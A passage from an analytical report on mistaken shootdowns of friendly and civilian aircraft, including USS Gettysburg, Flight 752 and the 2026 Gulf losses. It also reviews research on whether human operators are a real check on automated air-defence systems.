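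| The jet's own radar signals (Eyer) | An operator recognised them but reported this by pressing a button, and the message stuck in the software |
| The plan for the jets' return | The watch team did not understand it and thought every aircraft had landed |
| Warnings by voice | People on Gettysburg did not hear them or ignored them |

The first safeguard against human error was automatic. According to Eyer, Aegis sends a Mode 5 query before any missile launch and will not let the crew fire at a target that gives a valid reply. The F/A-18s carried the right equipment, but the safeguard failed because the ship did not reliably process the replies.

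The table also makes the safeguards look more independent than they were. Eyer traces three of the failures to one Aegis program, called Command and Decision, in which IFF replies, Link 16 positions and electronic-warfare reports were all getting stuck. If he is right, the absence of a friendly sign from all three told the crew no more than its absence from one. He also says that the program had reached the ship with these faults and that nobody had told the crew. (He reports a separate claim that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16 at all, in which case the software could not have shown its position.)

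The jets' speed may have been another clue, since a jet slowing to land on a carrier normally flies much more slowly than a cruise missile at 1,100 km/h. The Washington Times mentions "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly, but neither it nor the other accounts report the speeds and heights on the cruiser's screens. Without those figures, it is hard to tell whether the crew missed an obvious contradiction, as the crew of Vincennes did with the airliner's height, or saw numbers that a missile could have produced.

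The last two rows did not depend on the software. If the watch handover had included reading out a list of aircraft still to land, the new team would have known to expect more jets. Someone with a radio could also have stopped the shots, and some people tried. Eyer says a woman on the carrier announced over the air-defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but she did not repeat it forcefully enough for anyone to notice amid the noise. On the cruiser, the operator who had earlier received the friendly reply did not speak up in time.

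Eyer describes the orders that night as requiring ships to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". The invented doctrine statement that led the system to fire on a returning fighter with a dead transponder used almost the same condition, but here people were applying it. Under such an order, failure to identify a friendly jet was grounds for shooting it down.

### How the Navy explained it

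The Navy gives three causes of the shootdown in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025): Gettysburg had trained too little with the rest of the group, the group lacked cohesion, and the cruiser's crew lacked "forceful backup". Forceful backup means sailors speak up, and keep speaking up, when they think a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. The summary does not mention the equipment.

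The investigators cited the "deficient condition" of the ship's IFF and Link 16 in judging the captain's decision. They also found that watchstanders wrongly believed both systems were working, so the crew's mistakes are hard to separate from the equipment's faults. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, but it also lists the IFF malfunction among the reasons the jets appeared as "unknown".

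The investigators put most of the blame on the captain, Hodges. They found that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it, but also that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. Before the shootdown, he had objected to the re-tasking of the jets, which suggests that he saw some risk in it. But his ship's IFF had failed repeatedly during the deployment, and the investigators thought that he could have understood the problem and reduced the danger. The case against him is strongest on the IFF failures, because he had weeks to deal with them, compared with perhaps seconds for the tracks.

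Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who endorsed the report, also faulted himself, writing that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" from the group's faulty equipment and limited proficiency. Eyer argues that the Navy certified Gettysburg for deployment despite poor training results because it had too few cruisers to hold one back.

Hodges left the ship on 30 January 2025. Navy officials at the time called the change regular and on schedule, according to *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident Turns over* (2025), and The Washington Times describes it as the end of a standard two-year tour. Several accounts say that the Navy "relieved" him, a word used for ordinary handovers as well as dismissals. Eyer nevertheless thought that Hodges's career was over.

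### Repairs and retraining

The downed crew shared their account with squadron mates, and someone else posted it on social media before the report came out. Investigators found that the aircrew were upset because they saw nobody fixing the problem or taking responsibility for it.

By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults since the shootdown, officials told The War Zone. The IFF problem also affected ships other than Gettysburg. More than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the fighting by then, so other crews may have unknowingly relied on the same faulty identification data. A Navy officer said that the service and its contractors had worked "aggressively" to fix the software but were still working through a wider backlog of Aegis faults.

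The Navy's centre for surface-ship tactics is leading 15 changes to combat training. Hakimzadeh recommended sending his report to dozens of units. The Navy has also set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to use lessons from accidents in future training. A senior official told Breaking Defense that he could not say "with full confidence" that the Navy had addressed everything that might go wrong. He also said that 18,000 posts at sea were unfilled.

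## Mistaken shootdowns under drone and missile attack, 2020–2026

Crews on land now face much the same mix of slow drones, fast missiles and friendly aircraft as the crew of USS Gettysburg did. Newer land defences divide the work between people and software differently, depending largely on what they are meant to stop.

Israel's Iron Dome shoots down short-range rockets. Its software predicts where each rocket will land and normally ignores those heading for open ground, so the soldiers in the control station have fewer launches to approve or stop. The land-based Phalanx, the ship's gun mounted on a trailer, protects bases from rockets and mortar shells. Its rounds explode in the air if they miss, to reduce the danger to anyone who may be below. The Pentagon's 2023 directive allows for such a gun to fire automatically. Guns meant for drones usually have a camera as well as a radar, so an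 operator can look at the target before firing.

Suppose a gun can reach 2 km and an operator needs 10 seconds to approve each shot. A drone flying at 50 metres per second takes 40 seconds to cross that distance, which allows four approvals, while a mortar shell at 250 metres per second crosses it in eight seconds, before the operator can approve a single shot. The shell also follows an arc that no aircraft flies, so software is unlikely to mistake it for one. A drone moves much like a light aircraft, and it may belong to an ally, as the crew of the German frigate Hessen found. Automatic fire is therefore easier to justify against shells than against drones, because an operator has more time to check a drone and more reason to do so.

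### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

In the early hours of 8 January 2020, Iran fired about 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq used by American troops. It expected the United States to strike back, so it put its air defences on their highest alert and stationed mobile missile units near Tehran's international airport. It left the airspace over the city open. About four hours later, one of these units shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which had just taken off, and killed all 176 people aboard.

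The fullest independent account is the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), which a team of officials compiled from classified intelligence and public sources. The weapon was a Tor-M1 (also called the SA-15), a Russian-made vehicle that carries its own radars and missiles and a crew of three or four. According to Iran's final report, the vehicle's direction indicator was 105 degrees out of line with north. (Binnie, in *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner*, gives 107 degrees, the figure in Iran's first report.) An object to the south-east, at 135 degrees, would have appeared on the operator's screen at 240 degrees, in the south-west. The airport lay to the south-east and Iraq to the south-west, so an airliner leaving Tehran appeared to be coming from the direction of the American bases.

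The times below come mostly from Iran's investigators, and the Canadian team found nothing to contradict them.

| Tehran time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 06:12 | The airliner takes off with civil and military clearance |
| 06:13:56 | The operator detects it and takes it for a threat, probably a cruise missile |
| 06:14:19 | The operator tries to report the target to the coordination centre, but the message does not arrive |
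| 06:14:39 | The operator fires the first missile |
| 06:14:56 | The missile explodes near the airliner |
| 06:15:09 | The operator fires a second missile |
| 06:18:23 | The airliner hits the ground |

A person fired both missiles, and neither the Canadian nor the Iranian government attributed the launch to an automatic mode. The Canadian team called the launch "a deliberate and intended action" but found no sign that senior officials had ordered it or that anyone knew the target was an airliner. By Iran's account, the operator fired the second missile 30 seconds after the first, and only after seeing that the first had not destroyed the target.

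Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the aerospace force of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, said three days later that the operator had 10 seconds to decide. The timeline shows that the operator had longer, since he fired 43 seconds after first taking the aircraft for a threat and 20 seconds after trying to reach his superiors. That was still a short time, and although Captain Rogers of USS Vincennes had longer, he was also fighting gunboats.

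Iranian procedure barred a unit from firing without an explicit order, according to WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020), but the operator fired without one. Formally, this was a stricter control than Patriot's semi-automatic mode, in which the crew at the battery can approve the shot. It failed because the operator got no answer and made the decision himself. Obeying the rule would have meant not firing at what he believed was a cruise missile heading for Tehran.

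Hajizadeh blamed the failed call on either an overloaded network or jamming. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming and thought overload more plausible, but it could not confirm that the operator had tried to call. If overload was the cause, operators are least likely to reach headquarters for approval during an attack, when every unit is reporting at once.

The misaligned radar explains why the aircraft seemed to come from Iraq, but not why the operator took it for a missile. Experts told the Canadian team that the misalignment would not have changed the aircraft's apparent speed or hidden its climb. A cruise missile on its final approach does not normally climb steadily away from an airport. But the team did not know how precisely that vehicle displayed height, so the operator may not have seen the climb clearly. He may also have been watching an assigned sector, a wedge of the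 screen that he believed faced Iraq, and expecting anything inside it to be hostile.

An IFF interrogator might not have helped. The airliner's transponder was working, but Russian military interrogators often use a different frequency band from civil transponders. If this vehicle had the standard Russian equipment, the airliner could not have received its signal, and the lack of a reply would not have indicated whether the aircraft was hostile. The Tor-M1 can also carry a television camera, which might have shown the airliner's flashing lights, though the glow near the horizon could have hidden them. Iran has not said whether the vehicle had either device or whether the operator used it.

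Someone should have noticed the misalignment earlier. Nine flights had left the airport that day before Flight 752, eight of them after Iran's missile attack. If the operator had reported each one to the coordination centre as the rules required, the reported directions would not have matched the actual ones. Iran replied that the crew had introduced the error by moving the vehicle 100 metres at 4:54, and had then left it on standby until 6:07. By that account, Flight 752 was the first airliner to take off while the misaligned radar was searching. The Canadian team doubted that a unit on the highest alert had switched off its radar for over an hour, or that such a short move would upset the alignment.

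Iran's one measure to protect departing airliners was to have the military clear each one before take-off. Flight 752 received that clearance, but Iran has never shown that the missile unit was told. If it was not, the clearance did nothing to protect the flight, because the operator needed to know that an airliner was about to climb through his sector, just as the watch on Gettysburg needed to know how many jets were still in the air.

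Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft, then blamed the operator. The Canadian team put more blame on the senior commanders who had placed nervous missile crews beside a busy airport and kept it open. Canada was not a neutral party, since it had lost 55 citizens and was preparing to claim reparations, and only Iran had access to the crew and the vehicle's recorders. But Iran does not dispute the facts behind the criticism of the commanders, and closing the airspace would have saved the airliner whatever the operator believed.

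### A Ukrainian F-16 and a suspected Patriot

Ukraine lost its first F-16 on 26 August 2024, a few weeks after the first jets arrived. The pilot, Oleksii Mes, died while helping to repel a Russian attack. Mariana Bezuhla, a member of parliament, wrote that a Patriot had shot him down "due to a lack of coordination between units", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ukrainian F-16 Crashes in Combat, Killing Pilot*. The magazine noted that nobody had presented evidence for this. It also reported that the air force said F-16s and ground-based missile units had been working together that day.

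Bezuhla cited unnamed sources. The air force commander, Mykola Oleshchuk, accused her of defamation, but the air force did not directly deny that a Patriot had hit the jet, according to Michigan Public (2024). American experts joined the inquiry. President Zelensky dismissed Oleshchuk within days. Some saw the dismissal as an admission, but the defence minister denied that it was connected with the crash.

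American officials also disagreed with one another, or at least with the first Western official to speak to the press, who had suggested that a Patriot was responsible. Other officials soon told the New York Times that friendly fire was unlikely and that investigators were considering mechanical failure and pilot error, as Euromaidan Press (2024) reported. The Wall Street Journal's sources later revived the Patriot theory. They suggested that the cause may have been the lack of the Link 16 network on the Patriots Ukraine had received, according to EurAsian Times' summary of the story, *Patriot Missile Shot Down Ukraine's F-16 Fighter Jet*.

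The missing network could plausibly explain a mistake, but it doesn't show that one happened. Ukraine appears to have published no finding, so nobody has publicly established that a Patriot fired at the jet, let alone whether its crew approved the shot or had the battery in automatic mode. The case should not count for or against automatic fire unless more evidence is published.

Friendly fire is a real danger, whatever brought down this jet. RUSI's *Four Years On* (2026) reports that air defence is the Ukrainian air force's most common type of mission, because Russia has launched several massed attacks a week for most of 2025 and 2026. These attacks usually begin with many hundreds of drones. Pilots chase the drones through airspace that missile crews are also defending, so the most friendly jets are in the air when the crews have the most targets.

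### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a large air campaign against Iran, which the Americans called Operation Epic Fury. Iran fired missiles and drones at bases and cities around the Gulf. Shortly after 7 am Kuwaiti time on 2 March, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived.

US Central Command (CENTCOM) announced the same day, in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026), that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had mistakenly shot down the jets during active combat. Many readers took this to mean missiles fired from the ground. Kuwait has Patriots, and the first rumours blamed one, according to Newdick's *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026).

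Within a day, people familiar with the case were telling reporters that ground fire was no longer the leading theory (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by The War Zone (2026), three sources said that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three jets while Iranian drones were entering the country.

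The physical evidence fits this account. Footage showed an F-15E spinning down with its engines burning and both tail fins gone, which suggests that small heat-seeking missiles hit it from behind. The survival of all six crew members also suggests small missiles, because a large surface-to-air missile would probably have done more damage. A later video appeared to show the F/A-18 and an F-15E close together. Newdick could not confirm that the video was genuine but thought it was.

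No final finding has been made public. Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, reports that US Congressional Research Service data list the three jets as losses to friendly fire. This establishes that friendly forces fired, but not what they fired from. The best available explanation, based on anonymous officials' accounts and the pattern of the damage, is that a Kuwaiti pilot shot the jets down.

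If so, the pilot, not an automatic mode, decided to fire. A former F/A-18 pilot described the firing sequence to Newdick. The radar picks up a target almost at once, the computer points the missile at it, and a cue to shoot appears when the target is in range, but the missile launches only when the pilot presses the trigger. This resembles semi-automatic mode in ground-based systems, and the pilot would have approved all three shots. The former pilot could imagine one accidental launch, but not three.

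Nobody has explained the error convincingly. A former US Air Force pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a pilot should first query the other aircraft's IFF and, if there is no friendly reply, fly close enough to identify it by eye. It is unknown whether the F-15Es' transponders were on, but even the lack of a reply would not have justified firing at aircraft that were behaving normally. Newdick's source wondered whether a ground controller had directed the pilot to the wrong aircraft and the pilot had then "seen what he wanted to see". Another fighter pilot raised the possibility that the attack was deliberate, which Newdick found hard to believe.

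The Kuwaiti pilot had good reason to expect an attack. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before, and that week a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian bombers on their way to an air base. The pilot may have made the same kind of mistake as the crew of Vincennes, who expected an Iranian fighter and kept finding evidence for one. But the pilot was probably near enough to see the jets, whereas the crew had only symbols and numbers to go on.

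Visual identification can also fail. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots visually checked two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq, mistook them for enemy aircraft and shot both down, killing 26 people.

The Kuwaiti case also shows that early reports can mislead. "Air defences" can include fighters, so Central Command's statement was not necessarily wrong, but it pointed readers toward the kind of weapon that already had a reputation for such mistakes. New Lines' *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* quoted a retired service member on how the United States supports allies' Patriots, even though it also noted the report that blamed a fighter. Counting the first suspicions as facts would have added four jets, one in Ukraine and three in Kuwait, to the two that Patriot shot down in 2003, but present evidence doesn't justify adding any of them.

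### An F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz

On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 crashed near the coast of Oman, just after Iran's Revolutionary Guards had launched several drones and missiles at merchant ships and American forces in the area. The pilot ejected and was rescued in good condition. Two days later Central Command gave its preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected "due to incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'*).

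An American official confirmed to the Associated Press that American forces had fired on the jet (Toropin, 2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). Iranian officials had already said that another American aircraft had hit it. They were evidently right about who fired, but it is still unclear whether the weapon hit the F-16 or the pilot lost the jet some other way. The military has not named the type of aircraft that fired or its weapon, and a full investigation continues.

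Without those details, the role of automation is uncertain. If the other aircraft was a fighter, a pilot most likely fired the weapon, as in Kuwait, but Central Command's wording does not establish that the aircraft had a crew aboard. The statement does rule out a ship or a ground battery, and therefore Aegis and Patriot in automatic mode.

In the same announcement, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department would stop using "friendly fire" and call the engagement of American or allied forces by friendly units "Incorrect Targeting". The new term is less useful for working out what went wrong, because it suggests that somebody chose the wrong target. That is accurate for Gettysburg but not for the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003, where the officer who gave the order apparently did not mean to fire. Parnell's definition also leaves out airliners and other neutral aircraft.

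Both American losses of 2026 show that mistaken shootdowns can happen even when a ground-based computer does not make the decision. Pilots probably fired the shots. They had their own radars and, in at least one case, a clear view, but they still hit friendly jets during or just after drone attacks. Whether pilots are worse at this than automatic batteries cannot be judged from these losses, because nobody has published how often each had a friendly aircraft in its sights and held fire.

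### How many drones and missiles Iran fired

Missile defences came under far heavier attack in the 2026 war than in 2003, when Patriot engaged nine missiles in the whole campaign. The Gulf states together faced more than 4,300 Iranian missiles and drones, according to Lawfare. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) received the largest share in the first days and published running totals. Middle East Eye, Binnie's *Iran conflict 2026* (2026) and Aletihad's *UAE air defences successfully intercept 12 ballistic missiles, 2 cruise missiles* (2026) reported these totals.

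| UAE total up to | Ballistic missiles | Cruise missiles | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 165 | 2 | 541 |
| 3 March | 186 | 8 | 812 |
| 6 April | 519 | 26 | 2,210 |

The defences stopped most of them. By 1 March, the UAE said it had intercepted 152 of the 165 ballistic missiles (92 per cent) and 506 of the 541 drones (94 per cent). Qatar reported stopping 63 of 65 missiles and 11 of 12 drones. Dent, at the Washington Institute, took the first three days as a sign that the defences were highly effective. But these figures are the governments' own, and the governments counted differently. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* notes that the UAE published both detections and interceptions until 9 March and then only detections. The April totals, which Aletihad describes as weapons "engaged", may therefore include some that nobody shot down.

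These totals alone do not show that attacks were too dense for human approval. The 708 weapons of the first two days average one every four minutes across the whole country. From 3 March to 6 April the average falls to one every 28 minutes, a pace at which a single operator could have approved every shot.

Missiles do not arrive at an even pace, though, and even a small group can overwhelm a crew. In the earlier example of a Scud-like missile, the crew had about 17 seconds to decide, enough for one approval at 10 seconds each. On 6 April the UAE intercepted 12 ballistic missiles. One crew could have handled them all if they were spread over the day, but could have approved firing at only one if all 12 had come at one battery within the same few seconds. Daily totals don't show which happened, so launch times for each raid would be much better evidence of whether crews needed automatic mode.

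Four in five of the weapons in the April total were drones, and most were probably slow enough for an operator to approve each shot. A crew could in principle reserve automatic fire for ballistic missiles and decide on drones one at a time. Patriot batteries had a similar setup before the F/A-18 shootdown of 2003, and this approach has the same weakness.

The interception figures do not show that automatic fire is safe, because the Gulf states have not said which modes their crews used. Even if none of the UAE's 2,755 engagements hit a friendly aircraft with people aboard, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as one in 900 engagements, at 95 per cent confidence. That rate would also mean little without a count of the friendly aircraft flying near the batteries.

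A battery that fires at false tracks can also run short of interceptors for the next raid, even if it never hits a friendly aircraft. JINSA, a Washington think tank, estimated that the UAE and Kuwait might have used about 75 per cent of their Patriot interceptors during the war, and Bahrain 87 per cent, according to the Jerusalem Post.

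## Whether a human supervisor is a real check

Since the late 1980s, researchers have studied how much protection a human operator gives. An operator is a real check only if they refuse wrong shots at a higher rate than right ones. Suppose a missile defence system recommends 1,000 shots, ten of them at friendly aircraft and the rest at missiles. An operator who refuses 5 per cent of the recommendations at random will save half an aircraft on average and let about 50 missiles through. An operator who can usually tell the two apart might save eight aircraft and let five missiles through. The same test applies to an operator who vetoes shots in automatic mode.

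### The Navy's research on decisions under stress

The US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) after the officers of USS Stark failed to fire at a real attacker and the captain of USS Vincennes fired at an airliner, Iran Air 655 (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996). *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* explains that about a dozen kinds of information can help a crew judge an aircraft, but few of them have a clear line between threatening and harmless. Crews generally treat an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 feet as more of a threat, but heights in between are much harder to interpret. Iran Air 655 was in that middle range, at 12,950 feet, when the first missile was launched.

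*Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) lists the mistakes experienced officers made while using existing equipment in a simulator. They confused similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, or attributed one track's actions to another. Some kept their first judgement of a track through a whole scenario, whatever they learned later.

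The crew of Vincennes made at least two of these mistakes and may also have confused track numbers. The tests suggest that trained officers often make such errors under pressure, and that the crew of Vincennes was not unusually careless. But the tests do not show how often the errors happen at sea, because the researchers deliberately filled the scenarios with ambiguous tracks and time pressure.

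The team then built a prototype display for the captain and the tactical action officer, designed to organise the data without making the decision. In *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison contrast a "command" display, which tells users what to do, with a "status" display, which also shows them why. Officers who tried early versions wanted to see the raw data before deciding to fire.

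One panel plotted a track's height and distance over time, so nobody had to remember earlier readings. Another listed the evidence for and against treating the track as a threat, along with the assumptions an officer would have to accept. A later version added an arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, much as Admiral Crowe had recommended after the loss of Iran Air 655.

Eight expert teams tested the prototype in 32 runs. Each team played four peacekeeping scenarios, two with the new display beside its usual equipment and two without it, and the researchers varied the order.

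| What the researchers measured | Result with the new display |
|---|---|
| Critical tracks identified early and midway through a scenario | More |
| Critical tracks identified late in a scenario | No clear difference |
| Timely defensive action against imminent threats | More |
| Warnings sent and fire-control radars pointed at tracks | No clear difference |
| Sensor data exchanged by voice | Less |

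The display clearly helped teams notice dangerous tracks and defend themselves, which Stark's officers had failed to do. The evidence that it would have prevented the loss of Iran Air 655 is weaker. Morrison and colleagues do not report how many friendly or neutral aircraft the teams fired at. The officers in the study rated the evidence panel highly for avoiding such mistakes, but their ratings do not show how often the mistakes happened. With so few teams, a rare error might not have appeared.

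### Experiments on automation bias

TADMUS dealt with people who had too much to remember. Later experiments tested what people do when a computer has already given them an answer. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed the problem in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024). The review distinguishes two forms of automation bias: errors of commission, in which a person follows the system's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the system gave no alert.

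In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment on errors of commission that tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. They later repeated it with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes both experiments.

Each participant saw ten pictures of aircraft, for seven or ten seconds each, and judged whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. The clues were the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wingtips and tail. After the first answer, the participant usually received advice, which the researchers attributed to either an AI or a human analyst. They described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right. The participant could then change the answer.

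In the 2024 experiment, automation bias varied with knowledge of AI along a curve like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident. People were also more likely to change their answer if they thought the adviser was well tested.

The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier pictures, in which every clue was at least partly visible, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent), and the comparison group did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent).

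These percentages make people look more resistant than they were, because the totals include trials in which the AI was right. For wrong advice alone, the researchers' statistical model estimated the rate at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 per cent of trials) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6 per cent). Whether they thought the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference.

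The researchers also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, almost the same rate as the public. This probably overstates how much people distrusted the AI. The analysis was meant to include only trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer. But four of the nine experimental conditions used an AI, so about 524 of the cadets' 1,180 easier trials should have included AI advice of any kind, which is close to the 516 analysed. The 44.4 per cent therefore seems to include trials in which cadets had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

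The experiment's results for trained people are encouraging, but a Patriot operator has a harder job. The participants judged each aircraft before they saw any advice, whereas an operator usually sees the system's label first. They also knew that a decision was coming every few seconds and did not think a missile was about to hit them. Nor could the researchers isolate the effect of military training. The cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit, and the researchers tested them three years after the public. The cadets also answered 77 per cent of practice questions correctly, while the public answered 52 per cent, little better than guessing, although the researchers adjusted for this difference.

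The experiment also did not test errors of omission, which matter more in automatic mode, where a supervisor may watch hundreds of correct decisions before a wrong one appears. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Supervisors may therefore pay less attention to a more consistently accurate system.

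Better software can still reduce mistaken shootdowns if the gain in accuracy outweighs any loss of human checking. Suppose the software wrongly recommends firing at one friendly aircraft in every 100, and operators catch nine of every ten mistakes. One friendly aircraft in 1,000 will still be fired at. If the software then makes a tenth as many mistakes but the operators stop checking altogether, the rate stays the same. Any smaller improvement, with the same loss of checking, would put pilots at greater risk.

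### Would better automation have saved Iran Air 655?

Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, trusts the software more. His 2021 paper attributes the shootdown of Iran Air 655 to the "cognitive overload" of commanders who faced gunboats and a suspected enemy aircraft near a commercial airway. He argues that software that combined and processed the data better might have prevented it.

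This is plausible, because Aegis had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing while the crew reported that it was descending. A program could have shown a warning that the reports contradicted the radar. It could also have drawn the airway at its real width and shown that the aircraft was sending a civil code. But Crowe thought that Captain Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft as a threat even without the mistaken F-14 report. If he was right, clearer data would have helped only if the Navy had also changed its instructions to captains on unidentified aircraft that did not answer.

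The argument supports better displays and identification, but not automatic firing. Vincennes had warned that it would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. If a doctrine statement had applied this warning literally, the ship would have shot down the airliner about two minutes sooner than it did under Rogers.

CSET's review and the cadet study both overstate what Aegis did. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that it identified the aircraft as civilian, and Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin add that the crew rejected this correct output. But the Navy's investigation found only that Aegis had recorded a civil code and a steady climb. The case is therefore a poor example of people overruling a machine's correct identification, because Aegis had not made one. The crew had misread or ignored data from which they could have identified the aircraft as civilian themselves.

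Better automation also needs good data. In Hawley's later account of the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, Patriot displayed a missile that did not exist, and the IFF equipment on USS Gettysburg did not reliably show friendly replies. Software that combined such data more efficiently could have made the crews more confident in the same mistake, unless it also checked whether the sensors were working. Work himself warns commanders not to expect too much of AI, because it is brittle in unexpected circumstances.

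### Can people stay alert?

John Hawley, who led the Army's research on Patriot crews after 2003, doubts that training alone can make people good supervisors. Hawley argues that people are very poor at watching for long periods when nothing unusual happens, and that automation makes the job harder. An operator who seldom intervenes gradually loses track of the air battle. When something goes wrong, the operator must notice it and work out what is happening before acting. Simulators are of limited help because the situations that most need human judgement are the hardest to reproduce.

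Hawley calls the result the "dangerous middle ground" of automation, where the system is not reliable enough to leave alone but does so much that people cannot supervise it well. A badly trained crew makes it a "de facto fully automated system", whatever its official mode. By 2017, American rules had required "positive human control" of such weapons for about 20 years, but nobody had clearly defined the phrase. In his experience, officials could consider the requirement met by little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

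The F/A-18 shootdown of 2003 supports much of this, because the officer who gave the order apparently did not know it would set off the shot. But other Patriot crews in the same war were a real check. For example, officers at Alpha and Echo batteries doubted missile tracks and held their fire.

These crews had come through the same training system, so training doesn't explain their caution. Alpha had more time, and Echo had just seen a fatal mistake. People can evidently supervise Patriot well for a while if they have a reason to doubt it. Keeping up that doubt through months of correct tracks is much harder, and an army can't rely on a recent accident to keep its crews doubtful.

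Hawley wants to create that doubt in advance, through harder training, earlier testing, and experience that teaches crews when to trust the system. He wants Patriot units to be more like the crews of nuclear submarines and aircraft-carrier decks, who make few serious errors in dangerous work partly because they stay wary even when all seems well. He admits that such habits are hard to maintain.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), puts even more weight on design. It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in service, and calls for certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Patriot's history only partly supports that argument. Commanders changed the firing modes within days in 2003, and the Army later taught crews to question labels. But the Army could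 not quickly give operators new displays, narrower missile criteria or a network, and some of those changes took well over a decade.

### Is human control only nominal?

In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), the international relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts studied air defence systems from around the world and several mistaken shootdowns. They draw a harsher conclusion, arguing that decades of automation have left operators with a minimal role in choosing targets and that governments came to accept this without openly deciding to. Bode has since raised the same concern about other military software. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite her later work among the warnings that AI may turn operators into passive recipients of its output.

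According to Bode and Watts, meaningful control requires a person to understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, to know enough about the situation, and to be able to question the system's choice. The table applies these three conditions to five of the earlier cases.

| Case | Understood the system's weaknesses? | Knew what was in the air? | Had time to question the identification? |
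|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Partly; an operator left the IFF panel set near the airport | No | Yes, nearly four minutes |
| Tornado, 2003 | No; training had not covered false alarms | No; the battery had no network link | A minute at most |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Partly; officers knew of false tracks, but the director apparently misjudged the effect of "ready" | No | Seconds |
| Alpha Battery, 2003 | Enough to check the flight data | Partly | Yes |
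| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | No; the new watch did not know that IFF was failing | No | Yes, according to the investigators |

In the four shootdowns, nobody had an accurate picture of what was in the air, and more time did not make up for that. This supports Bode and Watts's view that a person at the controls may not have meaningful control. But Rogers's control on Vincennes was more than "nominal". He had the authority to decide, the system could not fire without him, and he delayed his decision before making a terrible mistake.

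Mistaken shootdowns are also poor evidence of how often operators are a real check, because they happen only when every check has failed. If crews refuse nine wrong recommendations for each one they accept, the nine refusals usually go unreported, while the one acceptance leads to an inquiry. The few publicly known refusals, such as Alpha's, mostly emerged because journalists or investigators were already looking into an accident nearby. Armed forces could settle much of the argument by publishing how often operators overrule the system in exercises and how often they are right to do so.

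### The Army, the Navy and USS Gettysburg

In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, and concludes that the organisation around an automatic weapon matters as much as the weapon. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita develop the same comparison in CSET's 2024 review. They write that the two systems have similar modes, but that the Army habitually favoured the machine's judgement while the Navy favoured the human's.

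Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. On Aegis ships, several qualified sailors help identify each track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned crews that their IFF equipment might well be "functioning improperly" and advised them to send aircraft to look at a contact that did not reply.

The comparison is good evidence that a service can choose how much to rely on its machines, but less convincing evidence that the Navy's choice was safer. With only two systems, it is hard to separate the effect of the crews' habits from that of their jobs. Patriot crews in 2003 were mainly waiting for ballistic missiles, which leave little time for discussion, and an Aegis ship has far more people to share the work. CSET also acknowledges that both approaches have led to deaths.

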